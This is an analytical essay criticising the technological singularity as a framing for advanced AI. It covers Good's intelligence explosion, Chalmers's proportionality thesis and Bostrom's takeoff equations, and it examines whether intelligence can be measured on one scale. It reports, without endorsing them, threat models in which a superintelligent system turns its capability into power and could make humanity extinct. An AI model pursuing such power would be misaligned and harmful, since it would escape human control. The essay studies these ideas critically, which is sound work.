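# The technological singularity as a framing for advanced AI: the arguments against it

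## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances so fast that it causes a sharp break in human history. In the best-known version, people build a machine that designs machines better than they can. That machine builds a still better designer, and so on, until the newest machines are far more intelligent than humans. Estimates of how long this would take range from hours to decades. Some writers expect it to end disease and poverty, some expect it to end the human race, and many think either could happen. The idea began among mathematicians, spread through science fiction and popular futurism, and only later reached academic philosophy. In 2026, heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, declared that the singularity had begun.

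### From an obituary to a philosophical argument

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend John von Neumann, the mathematician behind game theory and much of early computer design. Von Neumann died in February 1957, and the American Mathematical Society printed the memoir the following year. Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on as before. He paraphrased the conversation without quotation marks, so it is hard to tell which of the two men chose the word, and he did not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite, so the phrase suits a future that nobody can predict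 by extrapolation.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. His most quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, often dated 1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

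The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the name for these ideas, in a 1983 magazine article and then in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. That intelligence might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He added to Good's argument a limit on foresight. Science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. He also wrote that if the singularity never came, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work.

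Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, added growth curves to the singularity claim. His popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which Sandberg (2009) summarises in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. According to this law, each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces the methods that the next stage uses, so the process speeds up. As it becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, and it speeds up further. When one technology reaches its limits, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another takes over and the curve continues. Kurzweil extended his curves to predict human-level AI by about 2030 and the singularity around 2045.

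Academic philosophers mostly ignored the subject until David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, restated Good's reasoning as an argument with explicit premises. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this will lead to superintelligence, a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He made each step conditional on no "defeater" intervening, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster but no better. If each generation of designers works twice as fast as the last, design cycles of two years, one year, six months and so on all fit inside four years. Speed alone may help less than it seems. Vinge had already asked whether a dog's mind, run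 very fast for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned attention to how fast AI would reach superintelligence and who would be in control afterwards, which made the singularity a claim about catastrophe as much as about progress. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Bostrom thought it highly likely that the transition would take between minutes and a few years, and that the resulting systems could, if things went badly, make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will.

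Several of the dates predicted in these arguments have passed. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. In 1996 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put the singularity at 2021, but he later gave up that estimate. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right. Chalmers was more cautious. He allowed that it could take centuries, though he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half. The failed dates are evidence against the forecasters and against predicting dates from hardware trends, but they are only weak evidence against Good's mechanism, which is a claim about what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine exists.

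### Three claims under one name

In 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One is the moment when growth begins to slow. Most of the others fall into three groups, which Yudkowsky (2007) had described as schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder version.

Kurzweil's school holds that technological change feeds on itself and therefore accelerates. In the strong form, the acceleration follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's school holds that minds greater than ours will make the future strange and different in kind, and in the strong form, that nobody can predict anything about it. Yudkowsky calls this the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which no light can reach an outside observer. Good's school, to which Yudkowsky belongs, holds that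 using intelligence to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, the loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit.

People often treat these three claims as one, yet any one of them could be true while the other two are false. Suppose that all technology keeps speeding up for a century because each generation of engineers inherits better tools, but no machine ever surpasses those engineers or designs its own successor. Kurzweil's core claim would then be right, even though there would be no intelligence explosion and forecasters might do fairly well by extrapolating past trends.

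Now suppose instead that technology in general advances slowly for decades until one program becomes good enough at AI research to start Good's loop. The explosion would come without a long acceleration before it. It might make the future only partly unpredictable, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky illustrates the horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In his example, you must play as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move. But someone who could not predict any of its moves could still predict that it would beat them.

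Vinge's horizon can also arrive without accelerating progress or a runaway feedback loop. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. Machines eventually surpass people, who then share the world with minds they cannot predict. The change might even feel sudden, since we are poor at noticing differences among intelligences well below our own.

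In their strong forms, the three claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky points out that extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 conflicts with both of the other schools, because nobody can describe 2099 if the horizon is real, and the old trend stops applying once faster minds are doing the work if the explosion is real. An objection that refutes one kind of singularity may therefore not affect another. For example, a slowdown in the trends Kurzweil plots would tell us little about whether Good's loop of self-improvement is possible.

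AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, says that the term "singularity" is used inconsistently and that people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) have mostly stopped using it.

### What a singularity hypothesis has to contain

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues introduced *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays by supporters and critics, by describing the singularity as an event or phase that radically changes human civilisation. Thorstad takes from their work a form that fits most singularity hypotheses: the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate, and this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity is intelligence for Good and the amount of computation a dollar buys for Kurzweil. Other authors have used economic output or the flow of energy through a system.

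Eden (2016), who chaired that project, later gave a slightly different list in *The Singularity Controversy*, naming acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He explains in a footnote that the earlier definition left out superintelligence because it seemed to be implied. He also reports that someone can accept some parts of the claim without accepting all of them. The physicist Eric Chaisson agrees that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge, but he denies the discontinuity because, on a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones such as the appearance of life. Of the two definitions, the one with an explicit quantity seems more useful to a critic, because anyone who defends it has to state what is supposed to be growing.

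"Discontinuity" has two meanings. Thorstad and Eden use it for a break in human history, while researchers who study technological progress use it for a single advance worth many years of progress on the previous trend. Fast, smooth progress could cause a break in history without any such advance. The rest of this report uses "discontinuity" only in the second, narrower sense and calls the first a "break in history".

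The claim also doesn't require anything to become infinite. In many formal models of an intelligence explosion, capability does reach infinity at a finite date, and Sandberg complains that critics use this to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical, even though hardly anyone believes in literal infinity. Chalmers grants that physics limits capability, but his argument needs only that the limit be far above human level. That is plausible enough, since nothing suggests that human brains are close to the physical limit.

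### Feedback, acceleration and explosion

Much of the argument depends on three terms that writers often treat as one. Recursive self-improvement is feedback of any strength in which AI capability helps to produce more capable AI. Even a program that saves its developers an hour a week on the next version is an example. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, faster and faster, until they far exceed human ability.

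The weakest of these claims does not imply the strongest, because AI systems could keep improving their successors without growth running away. Suppose an AI system finds a change to its own design that raises its score on some scale of capability by 10 points. The improved system finds another change, but the easy ideas are gone, so this one adds only 5 points, and the next adds 2.5. If the gains keep halving, the total never passes 20 points, even though this is fully recursive self-improvement. If each improvement instead led to another of equal size, the score would climb by 10 points a round without accelerating. Growth runs away only if each improvement leads, on average, to further improvement greater than itself. Yudkowsky states the same condition and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one more.

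Outside inputs make it harder to tell whether an explosion has begun. Suppose the company in the example buys twice as many chips every year. Its systems may then improve at an accelerating pace even though the feedback alone would fade. An observer would see AI improving AI and progress speeding up, and could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion. The test would be whether progress kept accelerating after the company stopped buying chips. Even that would not amount to an explosion, because the acceleration might last two years and then run into a shortage of something that more intelligence could not supply.

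### What a critic can ask

Before a conference in Munich, Eden (2010) circulated questions about what exactly the singularity claim is, what is accelerating and by which measure, and what could refute the claim. Believers had seldom answered these questions.

If "intelligence" is a name for many abilities that rise and fall separately, there may be no single growth curve to argue about. Chalmers assumes a common measure to keep his argument simple, and admits that someone might reject it. Even if there is such a measure, its growth may not accelerate, or not for long enough to produce a singularity. Thorstad focuses his objection on this point and grants nearly everything else. Whether there would be a sudden jump is a separate question from speed, because rapid growth might come in small steps that leave people time to respond.

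Other questions would remain even if the growth were beyond dispute. One is whether intellectual capability brings power. A brilliant system can lack access to money, factories or weapons, and Bostrom's catastrophe depends on the system turning its capability into power. Another is whether the human being is a sound yardstick. Good measured his machine against "any man however clever", and later definitions do much the same, but posthumanist philosophers doubt that "the human" is a fixed and separate kind of thing that a machine could surpass. A third is how the singularity, as a story, affects the people who tell it and hear it. Good began his essay by asserting that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which would have given a reader who believed him a reason to hurry.

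## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to be a quantity, with a sensible way to say that one system has twice as much as another. The AI researcher Toby Walsh raises this only as a "quibble" in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), but it matters more than some of his main arguments, because the same progress can look exponential or linear depending on the scale. If four successive AI systems score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a test, their scores grow exponentially, but the logarithms of those scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which form a straight line.

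Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, so "twice as long" means the same thing whatever scale is used. Nobody knows of a comparable way to combine two intelligences, so "twice as intelligent" can't be defined in the same way.

Walsh then set the problem aside and assumed that a reasonable scale exists. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow, and he gave six reasons. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) answered each of them, although Yampolskiy had made much the same arguments a year before Walsh.

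### Walsh's six arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

Believers in the singularity often point out that silicon is faster than brain tissue. Walsh replies with Vinge's example of a dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has run the experiment. He says an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if sped up. He adds that most IQ tests are timed, so a mind that merely became faster would score higher. That argument depends on how intelligence is measured, because on an untimed test the faster mind might score the same as before.

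Walsh's "anthropocentric" argument is that many accounts treat human intelligence as a tipping point, although it is one stretch of a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. These accounts rarely specify whether a machine must surpass the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yampolskiy replies with the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a general-purpose computer can. Human level would then be special because it is the level at which a mind can compute anything computable. But an old laptop with unlimited memory can also compute anything computable, and it doesn't design anything, so the thesis doesn't locate a threshold for self-improvement.

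Walsh's argument from "meta-intelligence", which he considers one of his strongest, is that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but it was people who had improved deep learning, not the the speech recognition systems. People also find it easier to learn a skill than to become better learners. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence would by definition surpass people at AI research too, though he grants that this is probably the strongest of the six objections. His definition covers what a superintelligence could do if one existed, but not whether systems on the way there get better at research as they get better at everything else. Walsh's distinction still holds, although his example has dated because AI systems now do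 part of the work of AI research.

Walsh's argument from diminishing returns relies on the earlier case of gains that keep halving, whose total has a ceiling. Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, but it grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. A system that improved this way would have no ceiling, but it would not explode unless its rounds of improvement also became much shorter.

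Intelligence may also have limits. The speed of light constrains any computer, and Walsh suspects that complex systems have limits of their own, like the limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships that human social groups seem to have. He sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit, or that it lies far above us. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too distant to matter, and Chalmers's argument also depends on their being that distant. Yampolskiy observed in an earlier paper that computer scientists have solved checkers completely, so no player of any intelligence can improve on the best existing program. This is more awkward for both sides, because if we measure intelligence by the problems it solves, part of the scale has a maximum that programs have already reached.

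A numerical example illustrates the argument from computational complexity. Some problems of size n take 2 to the power n steps, such as checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices. A computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about 13 days for a problem of size 50. A computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem of about size 60 in the same time, since 2 to the power 10 is 1,024. Another thousandfold increase raises the size to about 70. Exponential growth in speed therefore produces only linear growth in the size of the problem the computer can solve in 13 days.

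Walsh admits that this describes the worst case and that AI mostly uses heuristics, shortcuts that give good answers to most real problems. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence need not solve the impossible problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. That seems right, but he also suggests that quantum computers would escape most of these limits. This claim is too strong, because the best general quantum search still needs about 2^(n/2) steps, which is also exponential.

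### Chollet's case against general intelligence

Walsh assumed that intelligence can be measured on a common scale, but François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, denied that there is anything for such a scale to measure. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that intelligence always fits a particular body, culture and set of problems. A newborn human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. Chollet compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

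He backed this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), argues that most of these possible problems have no pattern at all, unlike the world we live in.

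The reply uses the example of predicting coin flips. One program always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). After four heads in a row, that is 5/6. Within a few hundred flips, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the first program on the 73 per cent coin, and it also adapts to coins with any other bias. A person shown heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails soon sees the cycle, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads every time.

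Some minds are therefore more general than others in the world we have, so Chollet's use of the no free lunch theorem fails. But the coin example shows only that a person is more general than Laplace's rule, not by how much, and the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion depends on the size of such differences.

MIRI replies to the octopus example that people learned to drive cars and walk on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for either. Its preferred counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. This refutes the claim that no single system can surpass a culture's accumulated skill. It is weaker evidence that a system could do the same in science, because a computer can perfectly simulate millions of games of Go but can't run millions of drug trials in the same time.

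Chollet also argued from history that many systems already improve themselves. Robots build better robots, and science produces the tools for more science, yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. MIRI objects that world economic output has grown exponentially, but broadly concedes the point about recent science and blames bureaucracy, without offering evidence. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since the total number of great discoveries in physics may have grown linearly over a century in which the value of goods and services grew exponentially.

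In 2019 Chollet proposed a way to measure intelligence, although he had earlier seemed to say that there was no such thing to measure. He defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had, and he built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test it. The definition keeps his earlier point that intelligence is relative to a range of tasks. It also changes what he would count as progress, because a program that improves only through more practice has gained skill but no intelligence. Thorstad suggests Chollet's definition as one that defenders of the singularity could adopt.

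Results on the descendants of those puzzles give Chollet's 2017 essay mixed support. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that no leading model reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it released that version in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard supporting software. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long interactions. The rapid improvement since March counts against the essay, but the gap between the two September scores supports its view that performance depends on a system and its setting, not on the "brain" alone.

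### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The best-known attempt at a single scale for people, animals and machines is older than Chollet's essay. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed the definitions psychologists had offered and took their common core to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that observes and acts, and an environment is anything that responds with new observations and a reward. A game of chess qualifies, and so does betting on coin tosses. Their formula adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer program could describe:

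Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

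Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have worked before and repeats them scores higher. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute K in general.

This does answer Chollet, since the formula gives patternless worlds very little weight. It also produces a number, where the coins gave only a ranking. But because K is not computable, one can only estimate a system's score, so there is no historical curve to extend. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do. They wonder whether people would score very highly compared with some machine-learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses. The order of two agents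 can also change with the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents but admit that they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and without it the weights need some other defence. The formula also ignores the resources a system uses, so a system that needs a power station scores the same as one that runs on a phone if they act alike.

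The measure also has a ceiling, which makes it a poor fit for the claim that intelligence could explode. The weights add up to at most 1, and the total reward in each environment is also at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. An agent that scores 0.6 can therefore never double its score. A defender could instead plot one divided by the remaining gap to AIXI, which rises without limit as the gap closes, but they would be choosing that scale because it produces the curve they want.

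Perhaps no formula of this kind can work. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the view that intelligence is a messy collection of task-specific heuristics. They reply that a machine that mastered all the heuristics humans use would still be dangerous. That is a fair point about danger, but it doesn't supply the single quantity that an intelligence explosion requires.

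### Performance against computing power

Thorstad compares the growth in computer hardware with the growth in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and he doubts that many readers would accept that.

His main evidence is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which uses records of performance and computing power in several fields, some going back to the 1950s. The paper found that linear gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power.

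| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points higher | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points higher | 104 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points higher on a 100-point accuracy score | 5 |
| Three-day temperature forecast | error one third of a degree Fahrenheit lower | 22 |

There is very little evidence for the protein figure. The other three look solid, but the result depends on the units. Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Thompson and colleagues also found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019, which is linear growth in Elo but exponential growth in odds, at about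 24 per cent a year.

The other two units could not have shown lasting exponential growth, because an accuracy score cannot rise above 100 and a forecasting error cannot fall below zero. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept cutting the error by a third of a degree, nine more would bring it to zero, so the improvement from each increase must eventually shrink.

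A narrower version of Thorstad's point still holds. Even in odds, the unit more favorable to the programs, ten times the computing power yields only a fourfold gain. For anyone who improves a system by adding hardware, costs therefore grow faster than the benefit. But better algorithms can also improve a system. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that, because of such improvements, a modern chess program running on a single 1994 desktop computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Algorithms are also what a self-improving program could most easily rewrite.

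### A measure that does grow exponentially

Thorstad wrote that defenders who think these measures are unfair are welcome to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and that nobody had yet supplied a plausible one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since published a serious candidate, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's table of January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has one of 214 minutes, a 61-fold rise in 29 months. In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even if GPT-5's value fell by the full 20 per cent and GPT-4's did not change, the rise would be about 49-fold.

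The research group Epoch AI compares the same models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, a rise of about 24 points, which does not look like an explosion. The two measures are still consistent. The 61-fold rise in time horizon is about six doublings, so each doubling went with roughly four points on the index, much as each doubling of a chess player's odds goes with about 120 Elo points.

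The same progress looks different again when measured in a third unit, reliability per minute of human work. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. A time horizon of 3.5 minutes then implies that it avoids such a mistake in about 82 per cent of minutes, and a horizon of 214 minutes implies about 99.7 per cent. Reliability per minute has therefore risen by about 18 percentage points, towards a limit of 100 per cent, while the time horizon has grown about 61-fold.

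Of the three, the time horizon is arguably the most meaningful outside the test. Hours have a real zero and they add up, and an employer pays twice as much for two hours of work as for one. An Epoch point has no fixed value of this kind. But the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on tasks METR chose, and an employer who needs 99 per cent reliability would care about a much shorter horizon. METR also said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the curve is hard to interpret in the range most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

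Thorstad also required more than a steep curve. The chosen measure must be suitable for the singularity hypothesis, and above all a rise in it must bring a proportional rise in the ability to design better AI. Nobody has shown that a system with 61 times the time horizon is 61 times as useful for AI research. A more direct measure would avoid scoring intelligence. The test for self-sustaining acceleration, in which staff and chips stay fixed, needs only a record of how many months a research group takes, with the help of its own AI systems, to halve the computing power required to train a model of a given standard. If each halving takes less time than the one before, changing the scale cannot remove the acceleration.

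## The growth assumption in the arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom would still have to show that machine intelligence will grow fast enough, and for long enough, to far exceed human intelligence, even if someone found a good scale for measuring it. Each argument assumes something about how hard it is for a machine to build something better than itself, which Good leaves unstated, Chalmers names and Bostrom writes as an equation.

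### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. As Chalmers points out, three centuries of this would add only 90 points.

A quantity grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage in every period, so exponential growth can be slow or fast depending on the percentage. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, but only 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years.

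In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, like the design cycles in Chalmers's speed explosion, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. A rising percentage does not guarantee this. A quantity that grows by 10 per cent in its first year, 20 per cent in its second, 30 per cent in its third and so on will eventually overtake any exponential curve, but it will still be finite on every date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) counts only growth that reaches infinity in finite time as a singularity.

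The phrase "accelerating growth" is ambiguous, because a quantity growing exponentially gains a larger amount each year but grows by the same percentage. Chalmers models an intelligence explosion as exponential growth. According to Thorstad, most other authors have meant something faster, usually hyperbolic growth.

### Good's "unquestionably"

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it could design better machines than people can. But he gives no argument for the next step, to an intelligence explosion, beyond the word "unquestionably". Chalmers fills in some of the missing steps. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people could design a more intelligent one. The machine is a better designer than people, so it could design a machine more intelligent than itself. If a more intelligent machine is always a better designer, its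 successor could do the same. And if each machine does design a more intelligent one, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

Even if each generation of machines improves on the last, the gains could keep shrinking until the series levels off, which would not be an explosion. Good's argument requires that the gains not shrink quickly and that each generation arrive soon after the last, but he doesn't argue for either condition.

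A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley showed the gap in Good's argument with a parody. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher in all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers, who printed the parody in 2012, suggested that we may not be able to teach a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the human brain limits what any teaching can achieve. A defender of Good can answer that AI design differs from teaching in all these respects, but then has to say something about how AI design works, because the form of Good's argument is no more convincing than the parody.

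### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers attaches rough dates to his three premises. Unless something prevents it, he expects human-level AI within centuries, AI more intelligent than any person within decades of that, and superintelligence within further decades. His main support for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate on a computer. To get beyond human level, he relies on methods he calls extendible, which produce more intelligent systems when people improve them. Machine learning is probably extendible, but brain emulation is not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still a copy of the same mind.

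The step to superintelligence depends on the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For example, a system 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can make a system 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. At 10 per cent a generation, reaching it takes 49 generations, or about seven months per generation if it is to happen within 30 years. Intelligence grows exponentially if the generations all take equally long, and hyperbolically only if they get shorter.

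The thesis has to hold rather precisely over those 49 generations. Suppose the gain shrinks by only a twentieth each time, from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent to just over 9 per cent. The process would still look healthy after ten generations, but it would level off at about seven times the starting level, far short of a hundred.

Chalmers knew that the thesis was the most vulnerable part of his argument, and he offered several weaker versions of it. It has to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for perhaps a hundred steps. It can also concern a capacity other than intelligence, provided that the capacity amplifies itself, as programming ability might, and that other capacities, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with it. This avoids much of the difficulty of measuring intelligence on one scale, but the self-amplifying capacity must still grow without its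 gains shrinking too fast.

He gives two sentences of positive evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10 per cent increase in intelligence to produce breakthroughs that make the next increase much larger than 10 per cent. He then observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between the mathematician Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

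### Bostrom's optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's rule for the speed of an intelligence explosion is:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the intelligence of the system, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. O is optimisation power, the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. R is recalcitrance, the amount of that effort needed for one further unit of intelligence. Given these definitions the rule cannot be false, any more than a car's fuel consumption can disagree with the distance it travelled and the petrol it burned. Everything depends on how O and R change. Bostrom's argument is roughly this:

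1. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Optimisation power will probably rise during the takeoff, because a promising system attracts more effort and eventually supplies most of the effort itself.
3. Recalcitrance will probably fall.
4. The takeoff will therefore probably be fast, meaning minutes, hours or days, or moderate, meaning months or years.

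*Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, notes that Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff. It also explains his "crossover", the point after which most of the optimisation power comes from the system itself.

In Bostrom's numerical example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. The example begins with a system that has not yet contributed to its own design, and a constant amount of outside effort doubles its capacity every 18 months. Bostrom considers this rate roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, combined with better software. If intelligence, I, starts at 1 and time, t, is measured in months, this growth is dI/dt = kI, where k is ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385.

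The system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate of kI, which increases as I rises even though the effort behind it stays the same. By Bostrom's rule, recalcitrance must therefore fall in proportion to 1/I, so each new unit of intelligence takes half as much effort once the system is twice as intelligent.

Now let the system begin to work on itself, contributing effort in proportion to its intelligence. If the outside effort counts as 1, the total effort is I + 1, and

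dI/dt = kI(I + 1)

The solution is I = e^(kt) / (2 − e^(kt)). At the start, e^(kt) is 1, so I is 1. After 18 months, e^(kt) reaches 2, so the denominator is zero and I becomes infinite. The first doubling takes 7.5 months and the next three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. These equations reproduce all of Bostrom's figures.

Changing R while keeping everything else the same, including the initial speed, shows how much the result depends on falling recalcitrance.

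| If recalcitrance | the equation is | doubling takes | a tenfold rise takes | a thousandfold rise takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = kI(I + 1) | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | 18 months |
| stays constant | dI/dt = k(I + 1) | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13 years |
| rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = k(I + 1)/I | 15 months | 16 years | 2,100 years |

In all three cases, the system improves itself and puts more effort into doing so as it becomes more intelligent. The cases differ only in recalcitrance, or how hard the next improvement is. A thousandfold rise in intelligence takes a year and a half if recalcitrance falls, but more than two thousand years if it rises. Early on, an observer might have trouble telling the cases apart. After one year, intelligence stands at about 3.8 with falling recalcitrance, 2.2 with constant recalcitrance and 1.8 with rising recalcitrance.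 Given how rough any measure of intelligence is, 2.2 and 1.8 could easily look the same.

Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date can still be slow. If recalcitrance falls by only 7 per cent each time intelligence doubles, growth is still hyperbolic, but it reaches infinity in about 20 years instead of 18 months. Showing that a takeoff would be fast in Bostrom's sense therefore requires showing how quickly recalcitrance falls, not only that it falls.

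### The population that was due to become infinite in 2026

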